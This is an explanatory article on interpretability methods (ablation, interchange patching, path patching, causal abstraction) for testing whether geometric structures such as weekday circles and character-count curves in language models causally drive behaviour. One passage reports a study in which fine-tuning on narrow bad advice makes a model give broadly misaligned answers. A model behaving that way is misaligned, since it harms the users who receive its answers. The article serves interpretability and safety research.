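# Testing whether a representational manifold causally matters in a neural network: ablation, interchange and path evidence

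## What a causal claim about a manifold says, and the three tests for it

A representational manifold is a curve or surface on which a neural network's internal states lie as some quantity in its input varies. Interpretability researchers have found such manifolds in language models for weekdays, months, numbers, places and times. They typically combine a geometric finding, such as that the states for Monday to Sunday sit in calendar order around a circle, with a causal claim, such as that the network uses the circle to answer questions about weekdays. The geometry does not establish the causal claim, because a network may contain a structure that has no effect on the behaviour in question. Researchers call such a structure epiphenomenal.

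Three kinds of experiment test the causal claim. An experimenter can remove the part of the internal state that holds the structure, replace that part with its value on a different input, or follow a changed value along chosen connections in the network.

### Activations, subspaces and manifolds

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

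The most important activation here is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a running sum of the vector that stands for the input token and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes by adding its result to the stream. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at a single position. After the last layer, another linear map turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which the network converts to probabilities.

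Because the residual stream is a sum, one vector can carry many pieces of information at once. A layer can write to some directions without changing the others, and what it writes stays there until a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status. Any claim about a structure in the stream therefore has to start by specifying directions.

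A subspace is a set of such directions. We can write it as a matrix $P$ with $d$ rows and $k$ perpendicular columns of length one, where $k = 2$ for a plane. $P^\top h$ gives the activation's $k$ coordinates inside the subspace, $PP^\top h$ is the part of the activation in the subspace, and $h - PP^\top h$ is the rest.

The manifold lies inside the subspace, and researchers infer it from a finite number of points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) builds a weekday circle in the usual way. It averages the activations for each weekday over many template sentences, then fits a smooth closed curve through the seven resulting points in calendar order. The arcs between these measured points are interpolated.

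### Four claims of rising strength

"The model represents weekdays on a circle" can mean at least four things, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before:

1. Readability: a probe, meaning a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, recovers the weekday from them.
2. Effect: changing the content of the subspace changes the network's output.
3. Shape: the arrangement of the points (their order, their spacing, the curve between them) matters to the output, beyond the bare fact that the points differ.
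4. Use: on ordinary inputs, the network produces the behaviour by way of this structure.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there. The layer may still not compute refusal, since an earlier concept could drive both the activations and the refusal. If editing the layer changes the refusal rate, that supports a causal effect under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result carries over to new kinds of prompt.

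An intervention can change a network's output through a component that the network doesn't normally use. It may switch on a dormant pathway, a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes edits that succeed through a component with no apparent role in the task. Conversely, removing a component that the network does use may have no effect, because the network keeps redundant copies of the variable elsewhere.

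### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs the subspace. The experimenter runs the network on an ordinary input, stops at the chosen layer and token position, deletes the part of the activation inside the subspace, and lets the remaining layers compute from the altered vector:

$$h' = h - PP^\top h$$

This is zero ablation, since all $k$ coordinates become zero. Mean ablation sets them instead to their average over some collection of inputs, with $\mu$ the mean activation:

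$$h' = h - PP^\top (h - \mu)$$

Either way, the subspace now has the same content on every input, and nothing outside it has changed. If the behaviour weakens, that is evidence that the subspace is necessary for it.

Replacing a component's output with its mean can be better than replacing it with zero, because later layers may depend on the mean as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they switched to averages, which remove what varies between inputs and keep what is constant. The choice of replacement value can by itself change whether a test finds that a component matters.

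An ablation measures how much a particular reader depends on the subspace. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) trained decoders to read two quantities from one layer of a vision network. With the decoders fixed, it set the component of each response in the *other* quantity's subspace to its mean and measured the added error on 1,800 held-out stimuli. A newly trained decoder might still have recovered the quantity from what was left. In a language model, the later layers act as the fixed decoder, so a large loss after ablation shows that these layers relied on the subspace, but not that the information is gone.

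### The random-subspace control

Deleting any $k$ directions does some harm, so the size of a loss is hard to interpret without a comparison. The standard comparison is with a random subspace of the same dimension. The experimenter draws $k$ random directions, makes them orthonormal, substitutes them for $P$ in the ablation formula, and measures the loss again, preferably over many draws. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) uses such a baseline because it keeps the dimension the same but breaks the alignment with the task.

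*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows how much the interpretation of an ablation can depend on the random-direction baseline. In a small Pythia language model, deleting 256 directions chosen using probes reduced performance on a parity task by a relative 0.71, while deleting 256 random directions reduced it by 0.024. On a bracket-matching task, deleting 256 random directions reduced performance by 0.418, because 256 directions are a third of that model's layer. A relative loss of 0.5 from deleting chosen directions would therefore be strong evidence that they matter for the parity task, but weak evidence that they matter for bracket matching.

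For small subspaces, the random control has the opposite problem and is too easy to beat. A random $k$-dimensional subspace holds on average a share $k/d$ of a vector's squared length. With $d = 5{,}120$, deleting a random plane removes about 0.04% of the squared length, while a plane chosen by probing or for its variance usually holds much more. The control therefore matches the number of directions deleted but not the size of the change. The same problem affects the headline figure in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), where deleting a concept's direction reduced the separation between concept and non-concept activations at 2,552 times the median rate for a random direction. The random directions removed only about the $1/d$ expected by chance. The experiment also measured separation inside the activations, not behaviour, so the ratio shows that the direction carries the concept but gives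 little evidence about whether the model acts on it.

A stricter comparison also matches how far the edit moves the activation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses both kinds of control to study why fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave broadly. Projecting a small subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of equal rank changed nothing. Adding the subspace's content to the untouched model raised misaligned answers to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

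### Interchange

Interchange, which much of the literature calls activation patching, replaces the content of the subspace with its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter first runs the network on the source prompt, about the Louvre, and caches the activation $h_{source}$ at the chosen site. Then the network runs on the base prompt, about the Colosseum, up to the same site. There the experimenter sets

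$$h' = h + PP^\top (h_{source} - h)$$

and lets the later layers finish the computation. Inside the subspace the activation now belongs to the Louvre prompt, and outside it to the Colosseum prompt. If the output moves from "Rome" to "Paris", the experiment has produced interchange evidence. When $P$ spans the whole space, the formula reduces to $h' = h_{source}$, which is whole-state patching.

This test is strong because it predicts a specific answer. Many kinds of damage lower the score of "Rome", but few also raise the score of "Paris". The test also controls for everything the two prompts share. Both are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the swap cannot reveal where the model stores the language of the prompt. A positive result therefore concerns only the difference between the two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against extending it to inputs outside the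 distribution tested.

Patching can be done in two directions. Copying activations from a prompt that elicits the behaviour into a corrupted one tests whether the copied part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted prompt into the original tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. A part can pass one test and fail the other when the network combines signals like a logic gate.

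### Logit difference and interchange accuracy

The most common measure of an intervention's effect is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer token minus that of another. For the sentence about Mary and John, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on such sentences and gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the other.

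The measure suits transformers because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and so add roughly fixed amounts to the difference. It also ignores any component that raises both names' logits equally. However, the difference can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely, even if the right one has become no more likely. An intervention that breaks the model and flattens its output can therefore look like a partial success on a prompt where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

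*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines interchange accuracy as the proportion of interchanges after which the network gives the output that a stated hypothesis predicts. This proportion depends on how the experimenter draws the pairs of base and source inputs. If the experimenter draws the two inputs independently from the seven weekdays, they share a day one time in seven, so a subspace with no effect would score 14% on a copying task. Leaving out pairs whose base and source have the same expected answer reduces that score to zero.

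### Path patching

Ablation and interchange change a value at one site and let the change spread to everything downstream, while path patching confines the change to chosen connections. Heimersheim and Nanda give a case where this difference matters. Component A may influence the output only through component B, or it may influence the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the same signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them.

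Wang and colleagues introduced the version that most later work follows. It needs an original input, a new input, a sender (one attention head) and one or more receivers (the inputs of later heads, or the final state of the residual stream). The network runs four times:

1. On the new input. The experimenter caches all activations.
2. On the original input. The experimenter again caches all activations.
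3. On the original input, with the sender set to its value from run 1 and every other attention head frozen at its value from run 2. The MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. The experimenter records the values that the receivers would take.
4. On the original input, with only the receivers set to the values recorded in run 3. Everything after them recomputes as usual, and the experimenter reads off the output.

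Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open and count as "direct" by convention, though an experimenter could freeze the MLPs too. To test a subspace of the sender's output, one applies the interchange formula to the sender in run 3, changing only that subspace. Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure as a nested interchange, in which the receivers take the values they would have had under another interchange. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the procedure into a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour arises.

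For the new input, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, removing the information needed to choose between Mary and John. They averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of inputs. If replacing the normal signal on one connection makes the logit difference collapse, the normal output depended on that connection. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the output. This is path evidence, and it comes closer to establishing the use claim than a swap at a single site can.

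### A weekday stored as an angle

The three tests are easiest to compare in a network simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose its only task is to repeat the weekday that a sentence mentions. Number the days from Monday, 0, to Sunday, 6, and give day $k$ the angle $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$, so that neighbours stand about 51.4 degrees apart. An early component A writes the day into a plane with orthonormal directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the activation becomes

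$$h = r(\cos\theta_k\, u_1 + \sin\theta_k\, u_2) + c$$

where $r$ is the radius of the circle and $c$, at right angles to the plane, holds everything else about the sentence. A later component B takes the dot product of $h$ with seven directions, $w_j = \cos\theta_j\, u_1 + \sin\theta_j\, u_2$, and uses the results as the logits of the seven day names. Since $c$ has no part in the plane,

$$w_j \cdot h = r\cos(\theta_k - \theta_j)$$

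which is largest when $j = k$. With $r = 10$, a sentence about Tuesday gives "Tuesday" a logit of 10 and its two neighbours 6.2 each. The logit difference between Tuesday and Wednesday is 3.8, and "Tuesday" receives about 96% of the probability among the seven days.

Ablating the plane, with $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the columns of $P$, leaves only $c$, so all seven dot products are zero and each day has probability 1/7. Mean ablation gives the same result if the days are equally frequent, because seven evenly spaced points average to the centre of the circle. Ablating a random plane in a space of several thousand dimensions barely changes the logits.

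The interchange test replaces the point in the plane from a base sentence about Tuesday with the point from a source sentence about Friday. The logits become $r\cos(\theta_4 - \theta_j)$, and the network outputs "Friday" although the rest of the activation still comes from the Tuesday sentence. The network outputs the source sentence's day for all 42 ordered pairs of different days, so interchange accuracy is 100%.

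For the path test, suppose the network has a third component, C, that reads only directions at right angles to the plane. Sending A's Friday output only to B changes the answer from Tuesday to Friday, while sending it only to C leaves the answer unchanged. Together, the three tests show that the behaviour needs the plane, that the plane's content determines the answer, and that the connection from A to B carries that content.

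None of this evidence concerns the circle. Take the seven points and put them anywhere in the plane, scrambled around the circle or strung unevenly along a line, as long as no two coincide. Call the new point for day $k$ $p_k$, and let $x = P^\top h$ be the activation's two coordinates in the plane. Change component B so that its score for day $j$ is

$$p_j \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}|p_j|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}|x|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|x - p_j|^2$$

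The right-hand side is highest for the point nearest to $x$, so the network still outputs the correct day every time. On the circle, all points are equally far from the centre, so the term $\tfrac{1}{2}|p_j|^2$ is the same for every day and plain dot products are enough. After ablation, $x$ is identical for every sentence, so the network's answer cannot depend on the day and is right one time in seven. After interchange, $x$ equals the source's point, so the answer is the source's day in all 42 pairs. The path test also gives the same result as before.

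Joshi and colleagues call these arrangements an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. Passing the tests supports a claim about the plane. To test a claim about the circle, the experimenter needs an intervention whose predicted result depends on the layout, such as rotating $x$ by 51.4 degrees. In the calendar layout this moves every answer forward by one day, while in a scrambled layout it moves each answer to whichever day is next on the circle. Even then, the network might not use the layout, and it doesn't in a task where it only has to return the day it was given. It would use the layout if it answered "two days later" by rotating the point by twice that angle.

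### Causal abstraction

The interchange test needs a prediction, and the theory of causal abstraction provides a systematic way to make one. The researcher writes down a small algorithm with named variables, states which part of the network stores each variable, and checks whether swapping a variable in the algorithm gives the same output as swapping the matching part of the network.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in one hidden state. For the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. For 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing the first intermediate sum with the second changes the first calculation to 9 + 5 = 14. If the hypothesis is right, copying the hidden state from the second run into the first should therefore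 make the network output 14.

The test is demanding because neither input alone gives 14. The same test works with weekdays. Suppose the base prompt asks for two days after Tuesday, the source prompt asks for three days after Friday, and the plane stores only the starting day. Exchanging the plane should then yield Sunday, two days after Friday. If the output is Monday, the source's own answer, the swap has carried over more than the starting day. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still fail such swaps if it reaches the answers by a different algorithm.

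Causal abstraction thus adds a definite hypothesis about which variable is represented where, but by itself it adds nothing about shape. In Geiger and colleagues' construction, the map from internal states to values of the variable works like a lookup table. If an input produces a state, the map assigns that state the value the variable takes when the algorithm runs on the same input. Any seven distinct points can therefore represent the seven weekdays, however they are arranged. The map is undefined for states that no input produces, which on a weekday circle may include the arcs between the days.

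Whether those arcs mean anything is a separate empirical question. Gupta and colleagues argue that a claim of continuity needs evidence that intermediate activations occur naturally and affect behaviour in a way consistent with intermediate values of the concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, they moved the weekday activation around the fitted circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output changed little near each of the seven weekday points and quickly in between. Steering at layers close to the output gave a smoother response, so the result depends on the layer. They conclude that the early representation behaves more like seven separate states placed in a circle than like a continuous ring. A model with such a representation could still pass the ablation and interchange tests on its weekday subspace perfectly.

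## Character counts in line breaking

Emails, source code and scanned documents often wrap their lines at a fixed width, so a language model trained on them has to learn when to predict a newline instead of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Anthropic, which developed the model and employs the researchers, first published the study in October 2025.

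The task is harder for a language model than for a person because the model receives each token as an integer, which does not show how many characters the token contains. In the study's running example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit, making 46. The model therefore needs the number of characters in the current line (the character count), the maximum line width (inferred from earlier lines), and the length of the next word.

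To study the character count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve through 150 averages

For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with that count. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In the first three, the averages form a curve much like a helix, with neighbouring counts next to each other.

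The 95% figure describes activations averaged over tokens that share a count. Averaging removes the differences between those tokens, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely any one token follows the curve. Classifiers trained on activations after layer 1 to pick the count from 150 possible values had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, which gives a better idea of the noise.

The researchers' early attempts to probe and patch the model went badly, partly because they were looking for a single direction that encoded the count. Instead, they found the curve through sparse features, which are directions that a separately trained dictionary combines, a few at a time, to reconstruct activations. Ten of these features responded to the count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlapped, and usually two features were active at once, which suggested that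 the features were approximating a continuous curve.

### What a linear probe can miss

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that it accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. It is tempting to conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line. However, the regression only finds a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is close to the count. It puts no constraint on what the activation does in other directions. Suppose the activation for count $c$ lies on a helix:

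$$h_c = (r\cos\omega c,\; r\sin\omega c,\; sc)$$

Dividing the third coordinate by $s$ gives the count exactly, so a linear probe would reach an $R^2$ of 1. But if $r\omega$ is much larger than $s$, the representation moves almost entirely in the first two coordinates from one count to the next. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, with a third axis that rises almost monotonically with the count. The high $R^2$ in Haiku therefore supports the claim that the count is readable, but it doesn't establish the shape of the representation.

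The shape matters because of what the model has to do with the count. To detect the end of a line, it must compare the count $i$ with the line width $k$, and an attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them. If both quantities lay on straight lines through the origin, the product would be proportional to $i \times k$. For any given width, it would keep growing with the count and would have no peak near the end of the line. If both lie on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by a small offset $\epsilon$ before multiplying, which gives

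$$r^2\cos(\omega(i + \epsilon - k))$$

Within one turn of the circle, this is largest when the count is $\epsilon$ characters short of the width. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a curve can keep 150 values distinguishable without making the vectors for high counts very long.

### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether line breaking needs the subspace that contains the character-count curve, the researchers zero-ablated the top $k$ principal components at a single early layer. As a control, they ablated a random subspace of the same dimension. They measured the model's loss separately for newlines and for all other tokens. Ablating the count subspace had a large effect on loss only when the next token was a newline.

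The random control does not match the size of the edit, but splitting the loss partly makes up for this. If size explained the damage, we would expect the model's predictions of ordinary words to get worse too. The result is good necessity evidence for the effect claim. It doesn't bear on the shape claim, for the same reason as in the toy weekday network.

Gurnee and colleagues caution that a subspace found through features or PCA may also carry other features, because networks can pack more features into a space than it has dimensions (superposition). Ablation would then remove those features too. They consider the experiment more justified here because the count subspace is active on most tokens, which leaves less room for other features to share it. The small effect on other tokens fits this argument, but it does not rule out a second feature that matters only for newlines.

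The substitution experiment went further and gave the model a different count. The researchers took the aluminum prompt, whose true count is 42, and replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They tried many values of $c$ and also ran a version confined to the six-dimensional subspace, which in the earlier notation is $h' = h + PP^\top(\mu_c - \mu_{42})$. In both versions they edited three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", setting the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called" to keep the two consistent. By arithmetic, "aluminum" fits if the count is 41 or less, so a low enough substitute should make the model write the word. The six-dimensional edit was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

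This is close to interchange evidence, and it strengthens the effect claim because it shows that what the six dimensions contain influences the decision, not only whether they contain anything. It has three weaknesses as evidence about ordinary processing.

- The experiment used one prompt, whereas the ablation measured loss across many tokens.
- The substitute is a difference between class averages, not the state from a real source prompt. The edited activation may be an off-distribution state, one that the model would not produce on ordinary inputs.
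- The averages may differ in more than the count. A count of 120 can occur only in text wrapped at 120 characters or more, while a count of 10 occurs at every width. The average for 120 could therefore carry some information about line width as well.

The last problem is probably limited, because the researchers found that the model represents line width mainly on the newline tokens, which they did not edit. Some of it may remain, since they also describe a count feature that responds more strongly in texts with long lines.

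### Comparing the count with the line width

The evidence that the curve's shape matters comes from the attention heads that detect the end of the line. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at the current token by one matrix, $W_Q$, to get a query, and the residual stream at each earlier token by another, $W_K$, to get keys. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. In Haiku, each newline token encodes the width of the line it ended. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that attend to the previous newline when the current character count is slightly below that width.

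To see how these heads compare the character count with the line width, the researchers trained 150 probes for each. They multiplied the count probes by a head's $W_Q$ and the width probes by its $W_K$, then measured the cosine similarity of each pair. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After multiplication by a boundary head's matrices, the best-matching pairs reach a similarity of almost 1, and each count matches a width slightly larger than itself. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure. The boundary head in effect rotates one curve relative to the other so that they line up when the end of the line is near.

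This supports the shape claim in a way that the ablation and substitution experiments cannot. In the toy weekday network, component B could read scrambled points as well as ordered ones because it had a separate direction for each day. A boundary head is more constrained. If both curves occupy six dimensions, the head's comparison has only 36 adjustable numbers to produce suitable scores for 22,500 pairs of count and width. The arrangement of the points makes this possible, because a single linear map can slide the whole curve along itself. According to the study's appendix, a generic curve with high curvature does not allow such a map.

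The argument relies on weights and probes, though. Gurnee and colleagues also observed the heads on text and found that each head's attention to the newline peaks at a different distance from the end of the line. They did not rearrange the curve at a head's input and check whether the head's attention changed as predicted.

The model needs several boundary heads because the output of one is ambiguous. Head 0, for example, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Each head's output varies almost along a single line, but the sum of three heads traces a two-dimensional curve on which all the values are well separated. The researchers repeated both interventions on this two-dimensional subspace. As before, ablating it had a large effect only before newlines. Replacing the activation in the subspace at the last token of the aluminum prompt with the average for a different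 number of characters remaining changed the newline prediction.

These results suggest a chain from the count, through the boundary heads, to the characters remaining. But passing a test at each of two sites does not prove that the earlier one acts through the later one. A path patching experiment could show this by sending a changed count only to the boundary heads, or by changing the count while holding the characters remaining at their original value. The study reports neither experiment, and its closest substitute is an attribution graph, which maps how features excite or inhibit each other on one prompt. For the aluminum prompt, the graph runs from features for count and width, through features that detect the line boundary, to features that predict a newline. This gives some support for the use claim, but only on one input.

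### Deciding whether the next word fits

At about 90% of the network's depth, the model has to combine the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. The researchers averaged activations there for each value of each quantity. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and curve only moderately. If one quantity varies along one axis and the other along a perpendicular axis, every combination has its own point in a plane, and a straight line separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't.

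Gurnee and colleagues applied the separating plane derived from the averages to real text. It predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether the next token should be a newline, so a randomly chosen newline case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case 91% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word, because the researchers used the word that actually followed.

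This result supports only the readability claim, that a linear reader can access the information needed for the decision. The researchers did not edit this arrangement to see whether the decision changed. Orthogonality is also not strictly necessary. Any two directions that are not parallel would allow the same separation, although perpendicular ones keep noise in one quantity from affecting the other. The attribution graph contains a late feature that responds when the next word would overrun the line, and its two strongest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature for saying "aluminum". The researchers think linear separation is part of the explanation but that some complexity remains, for example in handling words of several tokens.

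### Inputs that disrupt the count

All the interventions so far put the model in a state the experimenter chose. Gurnee and colleagues also tested their account by changing only the text, using what they call visual illusions. They found that some counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the string "@@" in git diffs (listings of changes to source code), where it marks a place a line count might sensibly restart. If the account is right, putting "@@" into ordinary prose should draw these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disturb the newline prediction, even if the line length stays the same.

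When "@@" was inserted into the aluminum prompt, the heads attended to it as well as to the earlier newline, and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly. To check whether any odd insertion would do this, the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. A few sequences, mostly related to code or delimiters, badly disrupted the prediction. Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to have larger effects on the newline prediction.

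The researchers edited no activations, so the result cannot come from a dormant pathway switched on by an artificial state. This makes it the study's best support for the use claim, at least for the heads. It is weaker evidence about the manifold, because the experiment measured attention and the newline probability but not whether the model's count or width moved along its curve by the amount the distraction should cause. A string that looks like code could also change the model's expectations about the text in other ways, and the link between attention and disruption is a correlation. The researchers offer a misapplied cue from git diffs as only one possible interpretation.

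### Checks on other models

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights. Behavioural tests such as the "@@" prompts have also become harder to run. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the model as retired on 19 February 2026. Requests to it now fail on Anthropic's own platforms, though partner platforms set their own retirement dates. Independent checks therefore have to look for the same structure in other models.

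T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for this geometry in several open-weight model families. In most of the models, the average activations form a smooth curve ordered by position, with over 90% of their variance in three dimensions. This geometry is only loosely linked to how well the models predict newlines. GPT-2 had a weak probe, with an $R^2$ of 0.36, and GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7% of newlines correctly. But Gemma-3-4B's probe reached an $R^2$ of only 0.49, and the Gemma-3 models predicted at least 63.9% correctly. T-Tech ran no interventions, so its results cover only how the activations are arranged and how well a probe can read position from them.

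Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, intervened on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained two random strings of equal length, and the model had to predict where a third would end. The researchers took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced all activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when it was given the prompt with shorter strings.

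This avoids the problem with class averages, since the transplanted states came from real inputs. But it patches whole states, so it shows where the length information is, not which subspace holds it. Dunefsky and colleagues also found that the relevant heads' keys and queries lie on two curves, aligned so that a position in the current string generally matches the target length equal to it, much as in Haiku. The alignment evidence is observational, and two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study. Neither study ran a standard interchange, which uses a real source input, on the count subspace alone.

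## Weekdays and months arranged in a circle

In the line-breaking study, the evidence for the curve's shape came from weights and probes. For weekdays and months, researchers have tested the shape by moving activations to chosen points on and off a fitted circle and recording how the model's answers change.

### Finding and patching the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles without searching for weekdays specifically. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions like the one behind the sparse features in the line-breaking study. No single direction captures a circle, so an autoencoder tends to cover it with many similar directions. The researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored each group on how poorly its points could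 be split into lower-dimensional parts. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. In all three, the points lay in order around a circle. The open model Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them calendar arithmetic prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing.

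The researchers changed the activation at the token for the starting day. They reduced activations at this token to their five main directions of variation and trained a linear probe to map them onto a unit circle, with the days evenly spaced. They then replaced the starting day's point with the ideal point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers of both Mistral and Llama, this moved the answer almost as far towards the new day's answer as replacing the whole activation did. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token.

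This is good evidence for the effect claim. Two coordinates were enough to set the day, even though the experiment erased all other variation at that token. The two-coordinate patch also usually worked better than a patch of the five main directions, but that comparison is less informative because the five-direction patch left the rest of the activation intact, which could still contain copies of the original day.

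A further test used the autoencoder's plane, which had not been fitted to the arithmetic prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, writing a new day into this plane put the new answer 2.01 logits ahead of the original on average, compared with 2.58 for the trained plane. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave 2.32, while the plane trained at layer 8 had almost no effect. The autoencoder's plane is therefore less likely to be an artefact of fitting a probe to a few dozen prompts.

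None of these patches compared the circle with another layout, but one experiment came closer to testing the shape. Engels and colleagues wrote points in the plane into layer 5 of Mistral, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the top answer for each. The results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day. Most of these points are off-distribution, so the results describe how the later layers respond across the plane, including at points that ordinary inputs may never produce.

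### Times of day between the weekdays

If the circle represents time continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something like late Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" shifted the representation towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" shifted it towards Sunday.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

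They then tested whether the shifts affected the model's predictions, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size along the direction that separates late from early times, with its component along the circle removed, changed it by one to two hours. The model's representation of the time of day at this token therefore affects its predictions, but lies almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The small shifts around the circle can be read from the activations, but in this test they had almost no effect on the predicted hour.

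### Matching curves in activations and outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about the role of the shape in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They argue that the geometry of the activations and the geometry of the model's outputs reflect the same structure, and that moving along one produces movement along the other.

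Their main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?". They take the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where the model is about to answer, and average it over all questions with the same correct answer. The points therefore stand for answers, rather than starting days as in the work of Engels and colleagues. After reducing the activations to at most 64 dimensions with PCA, they fit a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

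They fit a second curve to the outputs. For each question they record the probability of each weekday, plus an "other" category for all remaining tokens, and again average over questions with the same answer. When the model is unsure, it gives some probability to days next to the right one, so the averaged outputs also form a loop in calendar order. They fit the curve to the square roots of the probabilities, so that straight-line distance is a sensible measure of how much two distributions differ.

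Distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlate less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

The experimenter tests causation by steering, which means replacing the activation with successive points along a path and recording the output at each. Between Tuesday and Friday, one path follows the fitted curve through Wednesday and Thursday, and the other runs straight from the Tuesday average to the Friday average. Each path has 50 points, and the researchers average the results over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moves smoothly from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it tends to jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes become more probable than any single day.

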